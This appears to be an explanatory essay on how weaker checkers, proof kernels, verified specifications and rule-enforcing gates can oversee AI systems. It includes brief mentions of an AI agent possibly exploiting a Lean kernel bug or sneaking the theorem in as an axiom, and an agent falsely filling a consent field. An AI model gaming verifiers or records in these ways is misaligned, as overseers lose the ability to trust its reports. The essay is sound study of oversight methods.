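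Say that A and B agree on 62% of cases, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%. The three differences are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The square of A's edge is then 0.24 × 0.12 ÷ 0.08 = 0.36, so A's edge is 0.6 and its accuracy is 80%. The same reasoning gives 70% for B and 60% for C. (The figures would fit equally well if all three edges were negative, so one has to assume that the verifiers are mostly better than chance.)

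The method depends on the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. If A and B had learned the same mistakes from the same training data, they would agree more often, and the equations would overestimate their accuracy and underestimate C's because it disagreed with them. Yeomans sees the same danger in using one language model to check another, and a method that learns from agreement is especially vulnerable to it.

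The method reached 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, which reduced the gap from 37.3 points to 10.7. It averaged 87.7% over all the tasks, about level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically for reasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores. This verifier kept up to 98.7% of the method's accuracy and used 99.97% less computing power to check each answer.

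That small verifier is about 175 times smaller than the Llama model whose answers it helps to select, so a checker can be useful while being far less capable than the system it checks. But it learned from verifiers with up to 72 billion parameters, which are called "weak" only because each was unreliable. Selecting is also easier than overseeing, because an overseer should reject every answer when all of them are wrong. All 100 of Llama's answers were wrong for 17.2% of the GPQA questions, and a selector still returns one of them.

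### Recognising facts, old and new

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, divide generation-verification gaps into three kinds. A *factual* gap exists when, for example, a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital. A *computational* gap arises in problems like factoring. They write that solving many such problems is "provably harder" than checking, which is an overstatement because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. An *aesthetic* gap exists when, for example, someone can recognise great prose but can't write it. There is no objective measure of who is right about aesthetic quality.

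Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each. All the models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

The researchers then changed the answers and continued training on the new versions. The models now gave the new answer, but when asked to check a claim, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The new training text did not include any statement that the old answer was now false. Text outside the laboratory normally omits this too, since a journalist writing about a new prime minister seldom adds that the previous one no longer holds the office.

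Widely used models show a milder version of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 false claims about which song held a given place in the American charts in a given week. The models rejected claims naming a random top-ten song more often than claims naming the song that held that place the week before or after.

Checking an answer can be harder for an AI overseer than producing one. Suppose a hospital lowers the maximum dose of a drug. A model that has learned both the old and new limits may give the new one when asked, yet approve a prescription that is only within the old one. A developer could avoid this by having the checker state the maximum before comparing it with the prescription, but its checks would then be only as good as its own answers.

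Checking seems easier than producing for older facts that haven't changed. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model will accept the right score and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88). Part of this advantage comes from the form of the question, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. Davidson and colleagues correct for this in their main measure by subtracting what a model could get by always giving the more likely verdict.

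This seems to conflict with the near-zero gap on trivia in *Mind the Gap*. The most likely explanation is that the wrong answers came from different sources. Qwen-2 judged its own mistakes, which it already found plausible, while GPT 5.4 judged wrong scores that the researchers had supplied. If so, checking would be only slightly easier than producing for an overseer built on the same model as the system it checks.

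Smaller versions of the models were worse at checking, and they lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, declined to answer most questions about obscure facts, which is sensible for a model that can't recall them, but it still gave verdicts when asked to check claims about the same kinds of facts. Someone who chose it as a cheap checker would get confident approval of claims on subjects where it would usually decline to answer questions.

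### Stronger systems make less obvious errors

The share of errors a checker catches depends on the system being checked as well as on the checker. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, on about 4,400 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Every model attempted the problems and also judged solutions from all 15 models without seeing the right answers.

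Models were less likely to notice that a solution was wrong when a more capable model had written it. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to notice. A stronger model might overlook a case early on but reason consistently from there, so its solution looked sound.

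A developer who measured the 68% and later replaced the checked system without retesting the checker would be badly misled. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the older system gets 40 problems in 100 wrong and the newer one 15. The checker lets through about 13 of the older system's wrong answers and about 12 of the newer one's. Users get more right answers than before, but almost as many wrong ones get past the checker, and those are harder to spot.

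On harder problems, the checkers still rejected wrong solutions at about the same rate, but they also rejected more of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues read the checkers' reasoning to find out why, and saw that many checkers solved the problem themselves and compared the results. In 39.1% of the cases where a checker rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution. A checker that works this way doesn't benefit from checking being easier than producing, because it is producing its own answer.

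Unsurprisingly, then, better problem solvers were usually better checkers. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. This supports the view that a checker needs ability comparable to the checked system's, but greater ability didn't always help. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers of mathematics. GPT-4o had little advantage on the easiest problems, on the hardest, or on solutions by the strongest models, and neither checker improved the results much in these cases. The main patterns also appeared in tests with reasoning models and with a much larger open model. None of the models studied is near the current frontier, but the effect depends on how the checker compares with the system it checks, so there is no obvious reason for it to disappear as both improve.

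### Judging research proposals

All of these problems have a known right answer, so researchers could tell whether the checker was right, but much of what people want an overseer to judge has no known answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, where a badly chosen project can waste months.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence, scored at least two points apart, and a model has to pick the one that researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked correctly in 60% of the pairs, narrowly better than guessing. The other models' results were all close enough to 50% to be explained by guessing. Another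 experienced researcher would pick correctly in an estimated 77%.

Even the 77% applies only to pairs chosen for being clear. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that the most common causes of disagreement were different expectations about how well a technique would work and different views of what makes research valuable. The preferences also weren't checked against results, because nobody carried out the projects. A model could therefore do badly on this test and still be a good judge of research.

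Some of the models' errors were cruder than that. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Developers could probably correct errors like these.

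Fable 5 scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *TASTE*, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The researchers' timetable supports the ten-minute figure.

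AI models do much better at research when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, with a separate coding agent running each one and reporting the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time. It had fixed problems, measurable scores and the chance to learn from a failed attempt, none of which is available to an overseer that has to approve a research plan before anyone carries it out.

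## Proof checkers and the statements they leave unchecked

Unlike a research plan, a mathematical proof can be checked by a small program once it is written out in full. The program only has to determine whether each step follows, not whether the theorem matters. Proof checkers are therefore the strongest case for narrow oversight. In 2026 they verified AI-written proofs of theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, although a proof checker can't find even an easy proof by itself.

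### How Lean checks a proof

To use the proof assistant Lean, someone first writes the theorem's statement in Lean's formal language. A person or an AI model then proposes a proof, and Lean's *kernel*, a small program that contains the rules of inference, tests every step. The process is easiest to follow on a theorem that nobody doubts, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat)
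    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is a number". The first three lines are the statement. It assumes that m is twice some number a and that n is twice some number b, and it concludes that m + n is twice some number c. The last two lines are the proof, which Lean expands into smaller steps:

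1. The assumptions supply a number a with m = 2a and a number b with n = 2b.
2. The proof offers a + b as the number c, so it has to show that m + n = 2(a + b).
3. Replacing m with 2a and n with 2b turns this into 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).
4. This equation is a case of the distributive law, which Lean's library has already proved from the definitions of addition and multiplication.

The kernel checks whether a rule permits each step. If the proof had used a × b for c, it would have needed 2a + 2b = 2ab, which is usually false, and Lean would have rejected it. The kernel doesn't have to work out why a + b was a good choice. That choice was the only step that took thought, and such choices take nearly all the effort in proving a hard theorem.

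The prover can be of any size and quality. A model that guesses wildly will waste computing time, but it can't get a false theorem past a kernel that works correctly. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) rely on this in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* to verify cryptographic code. Two commercial AI provers write the proofs, and because the kernel checks every one, the AI's output "cannot compromise soundness". This is a very good example of the premise that checking takes less ability than producing.

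### What people still have to trust

Someone can rely on a Lean proof without reading it, even if it runs to millions of lines, but they still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement.

A bug in the kernel can let a false proof through, as the supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture showed in July 2026. Lean now comes with four checkers besides the official one, and according to de Moura a single command runs a proof through all of them. One is the checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel had to check it, so users must still trust both. Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust, because Rust's compiler is unlikely to share any bugs in the software that compiles and runs the original.

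Breitner recounts that people used this checker to test an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog how, in the same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Both proofs had Lean versions. Some Lean users worry that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

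Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A confused or dishonest prover could add the theorem itself as an axiom, and the kernel would then accept a one-line proof of it. A tool called Comparator prevents this. The person who wants the proof supplies a file with the statement and a list of permitted axioms, usually three standard ones. Comparator then checks that the prover's file proves exactly that statement using only those axioms. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes Comparator as becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof.

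Somebody also has to run the check, which can require more computing power than a laptop has. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code was 13 million lines long, and the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic had lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

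The statement is the hardest of the three to trust, because no kernel can confirm that it is the one people meant.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, all describing results by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena, the three withdrawn ones did not.

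If OpenAI had put those arguments into Lean, the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. But the withdrawals by themselves are weak evidence for Lean. All three withdrawn manuscripts failed because of the same error, and about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. A single error would more likely than not have turned up among the manuscripts without it even if Lean made no difference. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to believe it catches sign errors.

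Having Lean code also doesn't mean that the kernel has checked a paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems released with code, around 38 (13%) had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the blog's author thinks the company published before some of the formal versions were finished. One manuscript presents a proof, with no restrictions, of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result.

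In those 38 papers, the kernel leaves some or all of the main argument unchecked. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" can't tell whether it is one of them.

The 13% figure measures how often the code leaves out the main theorem. It does not include mistranslations, where a formal statement looks like the main theorem but differs from it in some detail. For many of the papers, nobody has yet systematically checked for such differences, though the blog's author has no particular reason to expect problems.

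### When the formal statement is the wrong one

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the claim people wanted to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. Xena gives an unfaithful version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero. The mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel will reject any proof of a false statement, and someone who keeps failing to prove it may eventually notice why.

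An unfaithful statement does more damage when it is too easy to prove. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an unfaithful version of the fact that every prime number above 2 is odd. It says that if a number p is prime and equal to 4, then p is odd. No such number exists, so the statement is vacuously true, and the kernel accepts its one-line proof.

Statements like this can build up when a model translates a large collection of problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model translates 100 problems and 10 of the translations are empty in this way. A prover will easily prove all 10, but it might prove only 30 of the other 90. A quarter of the 40 proved theorems would then be worthless, although only a tenth of the translations were. According to the lecture notes, Google DeepMind had a model translate around a million competition problems to train its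 AI prover, AlphaProof. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person about eight years of full-time work.

Simple tests can catch some of these mistakes without anyone reading the statements. A developer can ask the prover for an example that meets all the assumptions, which would expose the assumption that a prime number equals 4. Asking for a proof that the statement is false would expose the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. Neither test would catch a true and substantial statement that is only Corollary 5.4 when the paper's claim is the whole conjecture.

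In the examples so far, a person who knows Lean could find the mistake within minutes, because the statement fits on a line or two. Statements in advanced mathematics can be much harder to check. The blog Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a central kind of algebraic object. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means. An AI system generated the library that contains them, and the blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

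The author considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is less circular than it sounds, because a definition that described the wrong object would leave the right one off the list, and the claim that the list is complete would then be false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to include extra objects would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error.

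### What one theorem about software guarantees

A proof about a computer program works the same way, except that the statement describes what the program does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, while such proofs used to take experts years. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, another proof assistant with a small kernel, and Keles says they total a billion lines.

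The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. A library can have several such programs, and Claude proved a theorem for each of 239. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms. Each theorem guarantees that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (A memory-safety error is reading or writing memory that the program shouldn't touch, and attackers often exploit such errors. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code for the program to test as it runs.)

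This is far more than testing could ever establish. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so even years of fuzzing would try almost none of them. The guarantee has several limits, though:

- It holds only for inputs below the size limit that enter the library through that test program.
- The program runs as a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time. Many real programs run several threads at once, and errors that arise when two of them change the same data are outside the theorem.
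- The theorem concerns code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. Most phones and laptops have other types, and the code compiled for those is different.
- It assumes a fixed amount of memory, and that the processor and the Linux operating system behave as the formal model describes.

Even within these limits, the program's output may be wrong. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the theorem, unless the test included an assertion about the output. The guarantee is still worth having, since Anthropic says that Claude found and patched bugs during the work, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. But a buyer who heard only that 123 libraries had been "verified" would expect a much stronger guarantee.

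Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they have proved. Experts used to trust that a verified system had a sensible specification, because verification took so much work that a researcher's reputation depended on it. Even then, systems such as the operating-system kernel seL4 still had bugs after extensive review. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those reviewers could read.

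Proving properties of the compiled program means that people no longer have to trust the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. This helps because compilers have many bugs. People still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, and no one can prove mathematically that a real chip matches its model.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A specification can be correct in every line and still omit a necessary requirement. Suppose a developer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most specialists would catch this well-known omission, but larger systems have many more requirements that a developer could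 miss.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe the most ambitious attempt so far to verify software that people use every day. Their AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read older messages. Nobody has to read the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but they depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the required properties and the processor. At 50 lines a page, the trusted part would fill about 520 pages.

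According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the proofs leave out group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, even if every proof were correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues sensibly chose a well-defined part of the system to verify, but the most dangerous errors may be in the rest.

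### Asking a broad model for the specification

If specifications are the bottleneck, a capable general model could write both the specifications and the proofs. In AlphaProof Code, an AI agent already does something like this, drafting the specification under human guidance. But no kernel can check the draft against what people want. Making that comparison is a broad job because it requires understanding the request, the formal language and the purpose of the software.

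Suppose a shop asks a model for a program that adds 20% tax to each invoice and rounds the tax to a whole penny. The tax office wants the rounding done once, on the total, but the model assumes it should be done on each item. On ten items at 3 pence each, the program charges 10 pence of tax instead of 6. If the same model also writes the specification, it will probably make the same assumption there, and the proof checker will accept the proof that the program meets the specification.

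A second model could write its own specification from the same request. Agreement between the two specifications is a formal question, so a prover can search for a proof of it and the kernel can check that proof. If the specifications disagree, at least one model has misread the request. But if both models assume that rounding applies to each item, the specifications will agree and the shop will still overcharge its customers. This method's reliability depends on how often broad models make the same mistakes, which is the problem a narrow checker was supposed to avoid.

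The method works better when there is already something to compare the specification with. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. Before trying to prove anything about a translation, they compared its behavior with real Python's on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then had to accept the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed. The proofs also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

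Comparing the copy with real Python is a narrow check on a broad model's work, and probably a good one, but it tests only whether the copy behaves as CPython does. Python has no precise written definition, so when CPython does something odd without crashing, someone has to judge whether it is a bug. New software has no earlier version to compare against.

Finding bugs also doesn't require as accurate a specification as showing that there are none. If a faulty formal model leads an agent to report a bug, a programmer can check the report by running the real software, but can't check a proof of correctness based on the same model this way. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a run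 like this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, a formal methods company with an interest in specifications needing experts, but their argument on this point holds without relying on their authority.

Having a broad model write the specifications returns the judgement to a broad system, but there is much less to judge. A reviewer of libsignal considers 26,000 lines instead of the compiled code and every way of attacking it. Once people have approved a specification, they can reuse it for each new version of the program, and a more capable prover doesn't make it out of date. The shorter an adequate specification can be, the more the kernel reduces a broad overseer's job.

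Some questions have no adequate specification of any length. Keles compares software to a car, in which the database is like the engine and the user interface is like the seat. Engineers can define what an engine has to do, but a good seat depends on taste and on who sits in it. Much of what people ask language models for is closer to the seat. A program can check a legal brief's filing date against the court's deadline. But it can't prove that a past decision supports the argument the brief builds on it, because that depends on how a judge would read both, and lawyers have no axioms from which to derive a judge's reading.

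## Rule checkers for AI agents

A program can stop an AI agent from cancelling a stranger's flight, though it can't judge whether a past decision supports a legal argument. Agents act through *tools*, which are programs that do things like look up a booking or send a payment. Each request to a tool contains the action and its details in a fixed format. A *rule checker* compares these requests with written rules and blocks any that break one. It is a symbolic checker, like Lean's kernel, but its rules come from a company or a regulator instead of from logic.

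### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers had a similar problem long before language models, because they wanted to use control software that was too complex to verify. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the complex one brings the system close to an unsafe state.

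Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or remove any, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The system therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast program has many bugs.

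Flying is harder, because there may be no test of whether a steering command is right. Sha's monitor uses a weaker check, rejecting any command after which the simple controller might not be able to keep the aircraft stable. The Boeing 777 applies this principle. Its main controller is new and complex, while its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote.

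*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the safe region more exactly. A state is *admissible* if it meets every safety requirement, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It is admissible until it hits the wall, but to stop in time it needs

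20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres

so it is recoverable only while it is at least 25 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should apply the brakes once the distance falls below 27 metres. (If the car might be accelerating, it needs a slightly larger margin.)

The monitor uses only speed, distance and braking power. It works the same way whether the main controller is a neural network or a person, and it can be far less capable than either. But engineers must be able to define the safe region, which they can do for the car because physics connects speed and distance to a crash. Nobody can define one for an agent that answers customers' emails, since there is no measurable distance between an ordinary email and a disastrous one. The car's monitor is also useless if the sensors miss the wall. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends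 the architecture to the software that perceives the surroundings.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

An agent has no brakes, but it can usually do nothing, so a rule checker can simply refuse an action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a gate can enforce. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
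- It must never send any recipient more than a fixed total in one day.
- Once the user withdraws its access, it must send nothing more.

The gate can enforce the payment limit exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. If the limit is £500 and the assistant has already sent someone £450 today, the gate allows another £50 and blocks £51. To enforce the withdrawal of access, the gate only needs a stored yes or no. For the email rule, it can look up the recipient in the approved list, but someone or something has to recognise personal data in ordinary prose. "The man above the bakery starts chemotherapy on Monday" contains no name or number, yet his neighbours would know who he was. Ray has a fallible judge decide whether an email contains personal data.

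A gate also can't enforce some precise rules. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment may stop a legitimate one, but the gate can't take the money back once it allows the payment. A gate can enforce a rule only if an agent breaks it at a specific action that the gate can refuse.

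Many developers put an agent's rules in its prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It recommends using prompts for guidance and a program to enforce any rule precise enough to be written as code.

### Most safety tests have no written rules

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. In 49 of them, the agent gets no safety instructions. In one, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but isn't told to put safety ahead of the user's request. Another 19 give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. So 85% of the benchmarks state no verifiable requirement, meaning one precise enough for somebody to prove that an agent's actions satisfy it. Seven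 do, and Hong and colleagues couldn't classify the other five.

Fifty-five of the benchmarks test general-purpose agents, which can do things like browse the web and run commands on a computer. None of them has verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, though one has rules for particular tasks. The five benchmarks with verifiable agent-wide rules all test agents with a limited job, such as handling airline bookings. This suggests that rule checkers work best when the checked system is narrow too, because people can go through a short list of tools and ask what could go wrong with each. But a limited job isn't sufficient, since the other 20 benchmarks for specialised agents also lack agent-wide rules.

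### What simple programs can enforce

Hong and colleagues then looked at the requirements for three specialised agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. The benchmarks for the first two agents came with rules. The medical benchmark didn't, so the researchers had language models write some. Removing sentences that didn't state a requirement for the agent left 126 requirements. The researchers judged that ordinary programs could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The figures were 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records.

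They considered six mechanisms:

- *API validation* tests the details of a request before the tool runs, for example whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.
- *Schema constraints* reject any output that isn't in a permitted format.
- *User confirmation* means that a program asks the customer to approve an action, so the model can't skip the question.
- *Response templates* replace the model's own account of an action with a message that someone wrote in advance.
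- *Temporal logic* controls the order of actions, for example by blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in.
- *Information-flow control* limits where data can go, for example by keeping other passengers' details away from the agent.

Simpler mechanisms were enough for 88 (95%) of the 93 requirements that programs could enforce. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control.

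Most of the requirements that the rule checkers didn't cover were of four kinds. Some concerned the agent's manner, such as a rule that a medical assistant should stay neutral. Others banned invented information. A third group prescribed the steps of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The fourth group needed common sense. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires a judgment about what counts as asking.

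Developers can sometimes replace a rule like this with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "please pay for my hotel".

To measure the effect of enforcement, the researchers ran each agent with the rules only in its prompt, then again with programs that enforced them. The table shows how often the agents broke an enforceable rule without the programs, and how many tasks they completed on the first try in each condition.

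| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to provoke violations, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of tasks. With enforcement, the rate was zero everywhere, but this was guaranteed because the same programs defined and blocked the violations.

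Completion rates rose with the restrictions in every case, although people often expect restrictions to make an agent less useful. The gains for the airline could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think completion rose because a blocked agent gets a message explaining which rule it broke, so it can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

### A share of rules is not a share of errors

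The 74% is a share of written requirements, so it doesn't measure a rule checker's coverage, which is a share of serious errors. Each requirement counts once, however often agents break it and however much harm results. Suppose a hypothetical airline has ten rules and programs can enforce nine. If the tenth bans invented information and accounts for 60 of every 100 serious errors, coverage is at most 40%. Errors that no rule mentions would reduce it further.

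Hong and colleagues cite an incident in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. The chatbot had made a false statement, and bans on false statements were among the requirements that programs couldn't enforce.

The airline experiment also shows that an agent can fail often without breaking any rule a checker can enforce. With GPT-5, enforcement removed violations that had affected at least 20% of tasks, but the agent still failed 30% of tasks while obeying every enforceable rule. Some of these failures may have been harmless.

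The 74% is also uncertain for other reasons. Programs could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%, for the two agents whose rules came with the benchmark, so the lower figure depends partly on rules that language models wrote. But the researchers couldn't implement ten of the medical checks they had counted as enforceable, because nobody on the team had the medical knowledge needed, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

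Written rules, like software specifications, can have gaps, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges this about its own rule checker. The limit in Ray's example applies to each recipient separately, so the assistant could send £500 to each of twenty accounts without breaking it.

### Deciding which checker gets which question

If an overseer contains both rule checkers and AI judges, something has to decide which one handles each question. A multiplication program can stay perfectly reliable inside a broader checker, as long as every question arrives with the right label. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026), who works for the company Confidential Core AI, tests whether language models can supply these labels.

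One of Rhodes's examples is a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the firm met the deadline by using the date an adviser learned of the conflict, the date it was disclosed, and a list of public holidays. If the adviser learns of a conflict on a Thursday, it must be disclosed by the following Tuesday if there are no public holidays, because Friday, Monday and Tuesday are three business days.

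Deciding whether a conflict is *material* (important enough to matter) requires judgement. An adviser who recommends a company in which her brother owns £200 of shares probably has no material conflict, but if he runs the company she probably does. If the firm gives this question to a program, the program may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, even though nobody has assessed whether the conflict is material. Rhodes calls this mistake *over-claiming*. The opposite mistake, *under-claiming*, is paying for a language model to do what a program could do, such as compare two dates. Over-claiming is more dangerous because the overseer never sends the question to a judge.

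The date check also depends on the judgement of which conflicts are material. The deadline applies only to those, so the program has nothing to check when nobody recognises a conflict as material. If the judge recognises 80% of material conflicts, even a perfect date check will catch only about 80% of the late or missing disclosures.

Rhodes collected 832 conditions of this sort and used four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) to classify each one by whether a fixed check could settle it. Rhodes measured the models' agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On clear cases, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Llama classified 145 of these conditions as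 ones a fixed check could settle, while GPT-4o classified only 41 that way.

One cautious policy is to use a fixed check only when all four models agree that one is enough. On the regulatory text, they were right in 97% of the cases where they agreed on this, but the policy found only about a fifth of the conditions that a fixed check could settle. It did worse on 73 conditions from the rules of a credit agent already in use. All four models called too many of these conditions checkable, and 7 of the 41 that they unanimously called checkable needed judgement.

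Rhodes thinks the models went wrong because an agent's rules look mechanical. One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the value shows only what the agent recorded. Rhodes therefore tried accepting a check only if it relied on records that the agent couldn't change and passed several other tests. This method accepted 20 of the credit agent's conditions, 3 of them wrongly, so 85% of its acceptances were right, hardly better than the 83% for unanimous agreement.

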